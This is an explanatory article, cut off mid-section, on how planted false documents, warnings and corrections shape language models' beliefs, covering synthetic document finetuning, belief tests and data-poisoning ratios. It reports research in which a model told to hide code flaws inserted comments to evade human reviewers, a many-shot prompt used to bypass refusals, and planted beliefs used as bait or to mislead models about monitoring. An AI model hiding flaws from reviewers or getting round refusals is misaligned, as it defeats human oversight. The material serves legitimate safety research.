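# How corrections, warnings and contradicting documents change what language models learn from false training data

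## How false documents are trained into a model and how its belief is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Almost everything it can state about the world comes from the text used to train it, and some of that text is false. Web pages contain errors, hoaxes and propaganda, and attackers can add more. In recent years, researchers have also written false documents to see what a model learns from them. A model trained on enough documents that state a false claim will often answer questions, write code and make estimates as if the claim were true.

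Whoever controls the training data can try to keep a model from believing a false claim by adding a warning to the false document that its content is false, fictional or unreliable. Or they can add a contradicting document, a separate text that states the truth or denies the claim. After the model has learned the claim, they can try to correct the model through further training or by telling it the truth in conversation. A human reader would normally take some notice of any of these, but whether they affect a language model depends on what it learns from a document during training.

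### Training on a text and reading it

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model works through an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and at every position assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training loss is a penalty for giving too little probability to the token that actually came next. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, the loss is

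L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a recipe contains the phrase "preheat the oven to 450°F", and the model, having trained on thousands of ordinary recipes, had given 350 a probability of 0.6 and 450 a probability of 0.02. If the number is treated as one token, the penalty is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. For 350 it would have been about 0.5. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make 450 more likely. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If the document opens with a warning, the model is trained to predict the warning's tokens too, and their penalties are added to the total. The warning also becomes part of the preceding text on which later predictions depend.

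Finetuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and researchers use it to plant claims in a model. Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed. For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their scaled product to W. If W is square with 8,192 rows, it holds about 67 million numbers, while B and A together hold about one million at a rank of 64 (their shorter dimension).

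Putting a document in a model's prompt, or context, differs from training the model on it. The weights don't change, and the model can use the whole text, including any warning at the top, while it composes its answer. Nothing of the document remains after the conversation ends. After training, the model has only its changed weights and can't look back at the text. A model's judgment of a document in context may not predict how training on that document will affect it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to rate 40 of their training documents. It marked the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, but training on those documents still changed its answers.

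### Poisoned data and planted claims

Data poisoning means placing content in training data, against the trainer's wishes, to change what the model learns. For example, an attacker might edit web pages that a crawler will later collect. Researchers do something similar when they plant false claims in their own models, but they know exactly which documents are false, how many there are and what the model answered beforehand. This makes planting claims a convenient way to study poisoning. It is an imperfect one because an attacker's pages would normally be scattered through a vast pretraining collection, while researchers usually take a model that has already been trained and train it further on a concentrated set of false documents.

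Studying attacks is not even the main reason researchers do this. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, give four others, all from AI safety:

- Some researchers deliberately build badly behaved models in order to study them, and it helps to be able to choose what such a model takes to be its situation.
- False information about a dangerous subject could overwrite what a model already knows about it.
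- A false belief can serve as bait, if it leads a model with hidden bad aims to do something that observers can spot.
- A model with wrong ideas about how its developers monitor it might be easier to control.

The post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* adds that instilling false beliefs could act as a deterrent, because a system would find it harder to plot against its developers if any of its beliefs might be a falsehood planted to catch it.

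Wang and colleagues tested overwriting on four subjects, including how to make ricin and Molotov cocktails. They trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on wrong instructions, then bypassed its refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples of compliance. The model almost always produced the wrong instructions, including a Molotov cocktail based on orange juice and baking soda. For overwriting, a model that only repeats the false claim may be good enough. Most other purposes need a model that acts on the claim unprompted, and this requirement has shaped both the training procedure and the tests.

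### From one false claim to 40,000 documents

The procedure is called synthetic document finetuning (SDF), or false-document training when the claim is false. Wang and colleagues adapted it from earlier safety experiments, and Slocum and colleagues refined it. This section illustrates the whole procedure with the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F (about 230°C), where ordinary recipes call for 350°F (about 175°C).

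Both groups start with what they call a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the false claim is true. It gives background, supporting reasons and consequences. This detail is needed because a false claim alone leaves many questions open, such as whether a year on Earth would still last as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. The universe context settles these questions in advance so that thousands of separately generated documents don't contradict each other.

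In the version by Wang and colleagues, a language model extracts a set of key facts from the description. For each fact, it brainstorms types of document in which the fact might naturally appear, sketches specific documents of each type, and writes them in full. For the cake claim, the types might include textbooks, news articles and academic papers. Finally, a model criticises and rewrites every document, removing placeholders such as "[Name Here]" and passages that reveal the truth.

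Wang and colleagues first reported that this last step, revision, greatly strengthened the planted claims. In June 2025 they added a note saying that a bug had exaggerated its value. The model writing the first drafts had never been given the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped modestly. In later experiments by Slocum and colleagues, one round of revision improved the results, but a second did not.

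The documents average about 500 tokens, so a set of 40,000 comes to roughly 20 million tokens, though many fewer documents can be enough to make a model believe a plausible claim. Generating one set costs about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with a cheaper OpenAI model, according to Slocum and colleagues. They mixed the 40,000 false documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4, a public collection of scraped text, and used LoRA to finetune the instruction-following version of Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They used a pretraining loss, so the model learned to continue the documents as it would any other text, and the training data included no questions and answers about the claim. Except where they say otherwise, they trained each model on one false claim.

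A model trained on false documents alone tends to bring up their subject where it is irrelevant. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, the planted claim concerns Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and the model mentions the drug in advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy. The web pages mixed into the training data reduce this tendency, as does a short tag at the start of every false document. The researchers exclude the tag from the loss calculation, so the model doesn't learn to produce it but can learn that the subject belongs after it. The rest of the document still changes the weights. Even with both measures, the trained models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

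Wang and colleagues worked mainly with Claude 3.5 Haiku and don't describe adding web text. To compare their generated documents with real ones, they took true news from after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end) and trained one model on actual articles and another on generated documents with the same number of tokens. The model trained on generated documents learned the news roughly as well as the one trained on articles.

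### Four grades of falsehood

Some false claims are much harder to train into a model than others. Wang and colleagues sorted their claims into three classes. Their "egregiously false" class included the cake claim and other bad baking advice, such as using frozen butter. Slocum and colleagues used four classes and 24 false claims.

| Class | Example of a planted claim | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
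| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports in the training data, but no basic knowledge of the world |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
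| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

Slocum and colleagues looked for a more exact predictor of planting success than these rough classes. They asked the untrained model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10, but the ratings predicted success only weakly. The probability the untrained model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question was a much better predictor, accounting for around 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures.

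A high score after training means less for the first class than for Roman concrete. The researchers had picked newsworthy real events, which tend to be surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The model therefore already rated the false version, in which the event never happened, as likely before training.

### What the tests ask about the cake

Saying that a model believes a claim is shorthand for saying that it answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true, and implies nothing about inner experience. The belief rate is the share of its answers that fit the planted claim rather than the truth. In most of Slocum and colleagues' tests, another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classifies each answer. Ambiguous answers are excluded, so a belief rate of 80% means that 80% of the unambiguous answers fit the planted claim.

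The simplest tests are direct questions. The model might be asked how hot the oven should be for a cake, either as an open-ended question or as a choice between 350°F and 450°F. In the most demanding version, it is given full descriptions of both worlds and must reason about which is real. Wang and colleagues also used a four-way multiple-choice question whose options need not include the truth, so a high score shows only that the model has absorbed what the documents contain.

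A model could pass all of these as a parrot, which is why Slocum and colleagues also tested generality, their term for whether the claim turns up in work where nobody mentions it:

- A downstream task is a practical job to which the claim is relevant. The model has to write the code for a smart oven, or build a web page with a sample baking recipe. What counts is the temperature that ends up in the code or the recipe.
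- A causal-implication question concerns a consequence of the claim. The model gets a question about heat-related safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens, which ought to be stricter if the ovens run a hundred degrees hotter.
- A Fermi estimate is a back-of-the-envelope calculation from rough guesses. Asked what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, the model has to reason about how long an oven lasts, and hotter ovens wear out sooner.

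Other tests challenge the model's belief. The researchers tell the model that it was just finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, or they show it a passage recommending a 450°F oven and ask what is wrong with the passage. In a third test, a second model argues with it over four turns, pointing out contradictions that follow from the higher temperature. Models mostly keep claims planted by training under these challenges and mostly abandon claims planted by a prompt, at least outside the egregious class.

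Probes measure belief from a model's activations instead of its answers. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a sentence, and a probe is a simple classifier trained on them, here to tell true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 true and false statements about which category a real-world entity belongs to (for example, that a certain airline is a company, not a plant). They then applied it to two statements about the cake, one giving the answer as 350°F and the other as 450°F. The result counts towards belief in the false claim only if the probe classes the 450°F statement as true and the 350°F statement as false.

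A probe trained on general knowledge might miss features that distinguish planted claims, so the same researchers built a stricter one. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not planted. They then trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. Without the planted truths, the probe could pick out the false claims just by recognising the style of generated text. If this probe still classifies a planted falsehood as true, no simple direction in the activations seems to separate that falsehood from real knowledge. Only some of the more plausible false claims passed this test.

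### Prompting, weight editing and training compared

Slocum and colleagues ran the generality tests on models altered by prompting, weight editing or training on false documents, and on the unaltered model for comparison. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions given before a conversation), making each as convincing as it could, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which rewrites selected weights directly. It treats a weight matrix as something like a lookup table, in which the internal representation of "the optimal temperature for cake baking" is the key, and it changes the stored value from 350°F to 450°F.

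After either prompting or false-document training, models used the planted claims in all three kinds of indirect work, though they used egregious claims less often on downstream tasks. Weight editing largely failed to produce this effect. The trained models did well on practical tasks even though a request to write software with a list of tools looks nothing like the articles and textbooks they trained on. Planted claims could also affect answers to distantly related questions. For example, planting the inverse cube law changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Although the training documents were all in English, the answers fitted the planted claims just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

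The published transcripts illustrate the difference. One planted claim holds that traders unconsciously place their orders at prices matching ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, and that a fictional Dr Elena Marconi discovered this in 2018. The researchers asked each model to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes combining psychology and quantitative finance in the northeastern United States. The model trained on false documents cited the invented research as a cause of booming demand and estimated about $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the effect but estimated $23 million. The edited model didn't mention it and estimated $23.4 million. The judge would credit both of the first two models with using the claim, although only the first model's estimate was far from the edited model's. An answer can therefore count as "more consistent with the planted claim" even if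 its estimate is close to the edited model's. With only one transcript per model, we can't tell whether the claim changed the estimate or the estimates differed by chance.

The edits failed because AlphaEdit is suited to replacing one short phrase with another, whereas a universe context is a story with many parts. Slocum and colleagues split each story into single-sentence claims, but many did not fit the required form, such as the claim that a 2022 abortion amendment in Kansas passed by a surprisingly narrow 52% to 48%. Shortening such a sentence to fit removes its link to the rest of the story, while leaving it long blurs the representation the method needs as its key. Adding many more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help. The comparison therefore shows that this kind of editing is bad at planting narratives, but it is weaker evidence about how the method would do on a single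 isolated fact.

Variety in the documents seems to be what makes false-document training generalise. Slocum and colleagues kept the training set at 40,000 documents and changed how many different prompts had generated them, going down to plain paraphrases of the universe context. Scores on direct questions hardly changed, but models trained on the more varied sets did far better on the indirect tests. A model can evidently learn to say 450°F from many rewordings of one page, but it needs to have seen that figure in many settings to use it when designing an oven.

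Carry-over may also weaken with distance. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that the political shift from training on liberal and conservative conversations shrank as questions moved further from the training material, though it still affected a task on gender bias. Opinions stated in conversation differ from factual documents, so this doesn't contradict the cake results, but it is a reason not to assume that every planted claim spreads as well as the cake claim.

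Good generality alone doesn't show that training did anything a prompt couldn't. Wang and colleagues found that putting the false description in the system prompt worked at least as well as training for plausible claims, but much worse for egregious ones. The challenge tests are needed to distinguish the two methods.

### Whether "belief" is the right word

Wang and colleagues define believing a claim as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts, though they say it remains uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Slocum and colleagues also consider belief depth, which they judge by generality, resistance to challenge and internal representations together. They draw on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing beliefs to a system is justified when doing so predicts what it will do. On that view, the word "belief" is justified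 here because someone who knows that a model "believes" cakes should be baked at 450°F can predict the code it writes for an oven, its safety advice and its budget estimates, none of which appeared in the training documents in that form.

One objection to measuring a model's belief is that there may be no single belief to measure. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models lack crisp, easily checked beliefs and have something closer to a collection of belief-like tendencies, so a test's result depends on which tendencies it picks up. When Slocum and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to pretend that a false description was true, it scored well on the open-ended and two-way questions. These questions can't be a test of belief if a model can pass them by role-playing.

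They answer that better tests can distinguish a model that is pretending from one trained on false documents. The pretending model did poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. They also built situations in which the false answer would cause real harm, so that pretending conflicted with the model's training to avoid harm. In these situations, the pretending model reverted towards the truth much more than the model trained on false documents did, for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff. This is good evidence that training on false documents does something other than teach a model to play a role.

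It does not deal with cases where a single model gives conflicting signs of belief. A model trained on the inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when shown the true and false descriptions side by side. Wang and colleagues report another case from their work on bait. They planted the claim that human reviewers always skip code under a comment telling them to ignore it, and instructed the model to hide flaws in the code it wrote. When asked to compare the two descriptions, the model almost never endorsed the planted one, but it still sometimes put such comments in its code, as if it believed the claim.

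The various tests tend to agree about an event just before the knowledge cutoff, so the choice of word matters little there. For gravity or the ignored comments, the tests can disagree, and "the model believes it" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the test. The same applies to any report that a warning or a correction has removed a belief, because a model may answer a direct question correctly and still set the smart oven to 450°F.

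## The view that repetition decides, and what happens when true and false documents are mixed

One view is that when training documents conflict, a language model learns the more common claim. On this view, the model has no separate sense of truth. Training rewards it for predicting text, so it comes to reproduce the proportions in its data, and a contradicting document is just one more example of a different continuation. Stopping a model from believing that cakes bake at 450°F would therefore require enough documents giving 350°F to outnumber those giving 450°F, regardless of who wrote them or how well they fit with everything else the model has learned.

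There are good reasons to hold this view. It can be derived from the training loss in a few lines, and it makes numerical predictions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes language models' token-level probabilities as calibrated, meaning that the probability a model gives a continuation matches how often that continuation occurs. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) also concludes that models learn a fact through a series of increases in its probability as the fact appears in the training data.

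### Deriving the proportion

Suppose the training data contain the same prompt many times, such as "Bake the cake at", and that f documents continue it with the false answer and t with the true one. Let p be the probability the model gives to the false answer, with all the rest going to the true one. The penalties add up to

L(p) = −f ln p − t ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, so −f/p + t/(1 − p) = 0, which rearranges to

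p = f/(f + t)

With 300 false documents and 100 true ones, p is 0.75 and the total loss is about 225. The loss rises to 277 if the model splits its probability evenly between the two answers, and to 262 if it is overconfident in the majority answer and assigns the false answer a probability of 0.9.

Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 by adding true documents means increasing their number from 100 to 900. Lowering it to 0.05 takes 5,700. Deleting false documents requires far fewer changes. With the 100 true documents left as they are, removing 267 of the 300 false ones also lowers p to about 0.25, so a filter that catches most of the false documents can lower p about as much as adding 800 true ones.

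### Where the formula breaks down

The formula holds for a single fixed prompt, but a model predicts from all the preceding text. Suppose the 300 false documents are posts on a baking forum and the 100 true ones are pages from cookery textbooks. A model that can tell them apart can predict 450°F on the forum and 350°F in the textbooks, which reduces its loss on these tokens from 225 to nearly zero. Training therefore favours learning both temperatures and whatever cue separates them. The counts don't determine how such a model will answer a user's plain question that looks like neither a forum post nor a textbook.

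Style can also affect which version a model favours. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on conflicting information. The models learned faster from formal text with few spelling errors, and favoured its version when texts conflicted.

The formula also assumes that the model starts with no prior training and ends up fitting these documents perfectly. Real finetuning starts from pretrained weights and stops after a limited number of steps. The recipes in the pretraining data should also count towards t, but nobody knows how many finetuning documents each one is equivalent to.

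p is also not a belief rate. If a developer sets the model to always give its most likely answer, a model that assigns the false answer a probability of 0.75 will give it every time. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that a model that is right to be 75% confident in an answer should always give that answer, because it will be correct more often than if it gave the answer 75% of the time. The paper also notes a general finding that finetuning models to follow instructions makes their calibration worse. Many of the models in planting experiments have been through that training.

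The derivation also assumes only one false answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that if half the documents state the truth and the rest are spread evenly over N different errors, a model that reproduces frequencies gives the truth a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/N. The truth is then more likely than any single error, even though it doesn't appear in a majority of the documents. This doesn't help against a planted claim, because the false documents all give the same answer.

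### How many false documents it takes

Slocum and colleagues trained models on sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 false documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. By 10,000, models mostly gave the false answer to direct questions about subtle claims and about events before the knowledge cutoff. Larger sets continued to increase belief in egregious claims, and belief as measured by the test in which the model compares full descriptions of the true and false worlds.

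None of these training sets included documents written to contradict the claim. Applied to the finetuning data alone, the formula gives p = 1 at every dose, whether there are 500 documents or 40,000. The dose must therefore matter either because 500 documents provide too few training steps to reach the loss minimum or because what the model learned in pretraining counts against the claim. This experiment can't separate the two explanations.

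Repeating the same documents can partly replace writing new ones. With the number of training steps held fixed, the researchers could use far fewer distinct documents without weakening belief in the more plausible claims, but belief in egregious claims did weaken. For the claim that human reviewers skip code under a certain comment, the belief rate on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50% when 2,000 documents, each used about 20 times, replaced 40,000 distinct ones. Repetition also made up for a very small LoRA update. With rank 1 instead of 64, one pass through the documents planted claims much less well, but ten passes planted them strongly.

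The number of documents is still a crude measure of repetition, because some documents teach a claim much better than others. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents and had Claude revise them to improve one feature at a time. They saw large gains when the documents agreed better with the universe context and stated its content more directly, but making the documents more realistic mattered much less. Plain expository text did worse than documents when the total number of tokens was the same. Invented conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents, but only if the model trained on both sides, not just the assistant's replies.

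Variety matters most for claims that a model has to use. In the baking experiments, training on paraphrases of one page was nearly enough for direct questions but not for indirect ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a similar result for invented biographies. Its training texts used 25 templates for each type of attribute and shuffled the order of the attributes. The model needed both the shuffling and some variety of wording to gain knowledge it could use flexibly.

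In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on short false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and trained matched controls on the true versions. With 500 statements per country, two small Qwen models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. With 1,000, both preferred the false capital every time, and all eight models preferred it in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons.

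The researchers then tested the models with a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight city cards, using only the model's answers to seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" False training raised the share of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over truthful training. Repetition had almost completely replaced the answer to "The capital of France is", but it had much less effect on answers to differently worded questions about the same fact.

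Belief levelled off early in an experiment with smaller doses. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts, with 1, 10, 100 or 500 documents for each. The belief rate was 0.08 with one document, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500, so the increase from 100 to 500 documents added only four percentage points. This apparent ceiling is far below anything the formula predicts, but belief might rise again with more documents. The largest dose here was the smallest that Slocum and colleagues used, and their models' beliefs mostly formed at 2,000 documents or more.

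### Contradiction already in the pretraining data

The four plausibility classes can serve as a rough ranking of t, from zero for events after the knowledge cutoff to a very large number of physics texts for the inverse cube law. Models resisted false-document training most on the egregious claims, as the repetition view predicts. Slocum and colleagues also cite Kang and Choi's 2023 work on how often words occur together in training data as evidence that models resolve conflicting claims by frequency.

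The best predictor of whether a false claim was planted successfully was the probability the model gave to the false answer before training on the new documents. This also fits this view. If a model's probabilities reflect proportions in its data, that probability indicates how much contrary data the new documents have to outweigh.

But the same correlation would appear if models resisted claims that conflict with the rest of what they had learned, even when few pages deny those claims outright. Many recipes give 350°F, but hardly anyone has written that Roman concrete doesn't absorb methane. A claim's prior probability reflects both direct contradiction and every other reason the claim might seem unlikely. Separating them would require controlling how often the pretraining data contradicted each claim, which Slocum and colleagues couldn't do because they started with a model that was already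 pretrained.

Models can also fail to learn false claims when there is no contradicting evidence. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) includes an experiment that replaced the object of each fact with a wrong one, such as Paris instead of Berlin as the capital of Germany, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the altered facts. When tested on facts it had not answered correctly before this training, the model gave the planted answer in 55.6% of cases, neither answer in 37.2%, and the correct answer in the remaining 7.1%. Presumably the model had already learned some of these correct answers but couldn't yet retrieve them.

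### Mixing true and false texts in fixed ratios

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tests the formula most directly. It pairs each of a set of well-established facts with a plausible wrong answer. For example, the fastest animal becomes the tiger instead of the cheetah, gold's atomic number becomes 78 instead of 79, and hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. GPT-5 proposed the wrong answers, and people checked them. The researchers then wrote each version into many short texts in the style of encyclopaedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers.

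They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 of these facts. In each run, 10%, 50%, 90% or all of the texts were false. Training lasted about 12,000 steps of four texts each. Afterwards, they asked the models about each fact in ten formats, including direct questions, sentences to complete and true-or-false questions. They classed each answer as correct, poisoned (the planted wrong answer) or ambiguous (anything else).

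Roughly 25% to 35% of answers were ambiguous at every ratio. Slocum and colleagues exclude ambiguous answers from their belief rates, so the last column of the table excludes them too. That column is calculated by assuming that 28% of answers were ambiguous at every ratio, the figure the paper gives for the 3-billion-parameter model at the lowest ratio.

| Share of false texts | p from the formula | Poisoned share of all answers | Poisoned share of clear answers (estimate) |
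|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 27–33% | 38–46% |
| 90% and 100% | 0.90 and 1 | over 55%, up to about 64% | 76–89% |

According to the abstract, poisoning ratios of 50% to 100% flip more than 55% of responses, but in the results section, about 30% of answers were poisoned at the 50% ratio.

The formula fits the clear answers quite well. The estimates match it when 10% of the texts are false, fall a little below it at 50%, and fall further below it when nearly all are false. These shortfalls would make sense if pretraining adds support for the true claims.

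The models' internal preferences match the proportions less closely. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers measured the difference between the scores of the correct and the planted answer at the last layer. This difference should equal the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the formula predicts +2.2 when 10% of the texts are false, 0 at 50% and −2.2 at 90%. The measured averages were between +3 and +4, then −1.5, then −4.5. They fell as the share of false texts rose, as predicted, but the model's preferences were stronger than the proportions justify at 10% and 90%, and at 50% it favoured the false answer on average. The difference also varied widely between facts. The same few questions came out worst at all three proportions, so some facts are evidently much easier to overwrite than others.

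The paper's step counts also allow a comparison between two runs at points where the same model had seen about the same number of false texts. After 1,161 steps on only false texts, it had seen about 4,600 of them, and the average difference was −4.8. By the end of the run with 10% false texts, it had seen about 4,500, along with some 40,000 true texts, and the average difference was still above +3. This is the best evidence here that contradicting documents protect a model and that the proportion of false texts matters as well as their number, although the two runs also differed in length and in the size of the weight updates at each point.

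All of this assumes that each fact had roughly the same mix of true and false documents as the whole corpus. Churina and colleagues define the ratio over the whole corpus and don't report it for each fact. If a 10% ratio meant that one fact in ten appeared only in its false version, the poisoned share would follow the ratio automatically, and we would learn nothing from the experiment about how models resolve conflicts between documents.

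*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) also used an even mix, giving models two biographies for each of 1,000 invented people, identical except for one detail such as the university. On these people, the models' uncertainty about the next word rose in the last few layers. In GPT-2 XL, the average entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, climbed towards 1, while in a model trained on only one biography per person it fell towards 0. If the unit is bits, 1 is the entropy of an even split between two answers.

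### Sudden flips and late layers

Churina and colleagues found that a model stably preferred the correct answer over many checkpoints, then switched to the planted one within a short stretch of training. They conclude that belief does not change smoothly with exposure. When all the texts were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps, or fewer than 80 texts per fact.

Some of that abruptness may come from the measurement. A test that only checks which of two answers scores higher shows no change until the scores cross, however far they have already moved. In Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model, on facts where it still preferred the true capital after 500 false statements, the false capital's score relative to the true one had risen from −18.4 to −0.15 nats per token (nats are the units of the natural logarithm). Such a test counts these facts as unaffected, though a few more false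 statements would probably have reversed the model's preference.

To find where in the network the change happens, Churina and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that turns the activations at each layer into a prediction as if that layer were the last. In the 3-billion-parameter model, when at least half the texts were false, the planted answer overtook the correct one mainly in layers 25 to 36, the final third of the network. For the fastest animal, the poisoned model favoured the cheetah until about layer 26 and then switched sharply to the tiger. For some facts the change came much earlier, and the planted okapi overtook the zebra as early as layer 9.

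They also tried to restore the correct answer by patching, which means copying activations from a clean checkpoint into the poisoned model at a chosen layer while it processes the question. This recovered the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. It worked best near the top of the network, and less well the more strongly the model preferred the planted answer. Patching therefore shows that some of the damage is reversible, but it is weaker evidence of where the false fact is stored. A patch close to the output copies in most of the clean model's finished answer, so we would expect it to work wherever the fact is stored.

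The models could also defend the planted facts, at least early in training. When asked to explain why the atomic number of helium is 4, one replied that helium has four protons. Later checkpoints still gave the wrong answers, but when asked to justify them they produced repetition or forum chatter. The paper attributes a sharp drop in commonsense reasoning to the poison, but this is doubtful because scores fell about as much without it. On the HellaSwag benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter model's average score fell by 0.12 to 0.16 in the poisoned runs, and by 0.15 to 0.17 in the later checkpoints of the same model trained on unpoisoned data. Tian and Rizoiu found much the same when they trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on false capitals. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell by 4.39 points, only 0.31 points more than after truthful training.

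### Unrelated text does not dilute a claim

In the formula, t counts only documents that complete the same prompt differently. Text on other subjects isn't counted, so a model can learn a false claim even if the claim makes up a tiny part of the training data. In the main experiments by Slocum and colleagues, half the training documents were ordinary web pages, and the models still came to believe the planted claims.

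Tian and Rizoiu tested a much smaller share of false text, using real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. They trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. Afterwards, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Most of the questions did not mention arson. An attacker who plants false pages on the web may therefore only need them to outnumber the other pages on the same subject.

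In this experiment, the corrected posts replaced the false ones instead of being mixed with them, so the results don't show how many corrections would offset 100 false passages. They do show that a correction has to cover the right part of the claim. In a further test, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Texts that referred to arrests led the model to generate claims of arson arrests even when the texts gave the correct figure of 24. A contradicting document that corrects the number but keeps the misleading wording therefore counts as another false document.

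### Order and forgetting

The formula gives 300 false documents the same weight at the start of training as at the end, even though models forget. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* finds that forgetting follows a power law in the number of training steps, so losses are steep at first and then slow down. Models forget faster when the training data contain duplicates, and larger batches (more text per training step) make them more resistant to forgetting. If a model sees 900 true documents early and 300 false ones just before training ends, the probability of the false answer could therefore finish well above the 0.25 that the formula gives. *Fresh in memory* (2025) also reports that a model's activations encode, in a simple linear form, how recently it trained on something.

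Whether a model retains a fact can depend more on how later documents are written than on how the earlier ones were. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching a model one fact and then ten more, either by repeating a statement or by giving varied examples. When the ten later facts came as repeated statements, the model could still answer questions about the original fact only 8% to 9% of the time, compared with 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples. How the model had learned the original fact made little difference. Even after the model stopped answering questions about that fact, the statement could remain more likely than before training, so the probability in the formula can stay raised while the belief rate falls.

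That experiment concerns facts displaced by other facts, not by documents that contradict them. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing models trained on the same true and false documents in opposite orders. Nor does anyone seem to have kept a full, varied set of false documents about one planted claim fixed, added more and more varied true ones, and tested the model on indirect tasks. *Layer of Truth* used short texts and questions from general-knowledge quizzes. For the cake claim, the repetition view predicts that adding 40,000 documents giving 350°F to the 40,000 giving 450°F should reduce the probability of the false answer to a half or lower, because the recipes in the pretraining data also count towards the true answer.

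## The view that models learn which sources to trust

A language model may give more weight to a page from a cookery textbook than to a post on a baking forum, as a careful reader would, whereas counting documents treats the two equally. On this view, a model picks up during training which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of its data, and it then learns more from new text of those kinds. Saying that a model "trusts" textbooks more than forums means only that the same claim changes its later answers more when it comes from a textbook.

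The strongest version of the view predicts that one good correction can outweigh many repetitions of a false claim. For example, an ideal reasoner might be undecided between 350°F and 450°F, and know that textbooks are right 99% of the time and forum posts 55% of the time. A textbook page multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.99/0.01, or 99. Each forum post multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. If the posters make their mistakes independently, it takes 23 posts to outweigh the page. With 22 posts giving 450°F and one page giving 350°F, the probability of the false answer is 0.96 under the repetition formula and 0.46 for this reasoner.

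In ordinary training, a model has to predict both the forum's tokens and the textbook's, so it isn't obvious why this would produce anything like this reasoner. If it does, the reason is probably how documents relate to each other. An accurate encyclopaedia article helps a model predict thousands of other pages on the subject, while a crank's post helps it predict very little.

### Teaching a model that one source is reliable

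In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) built a small artificial setting in which they controlled these links completely. They gave 4,000 famous people aliases made of random characters. A "definition" is a short line that pairs an alias with a name. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, xyz is the alias and qwerty is a tag that stands for the source. The two main tags are random strings, so the model can't have learned anything about either from its earlier training.

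The main experiment used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and ran as follows:

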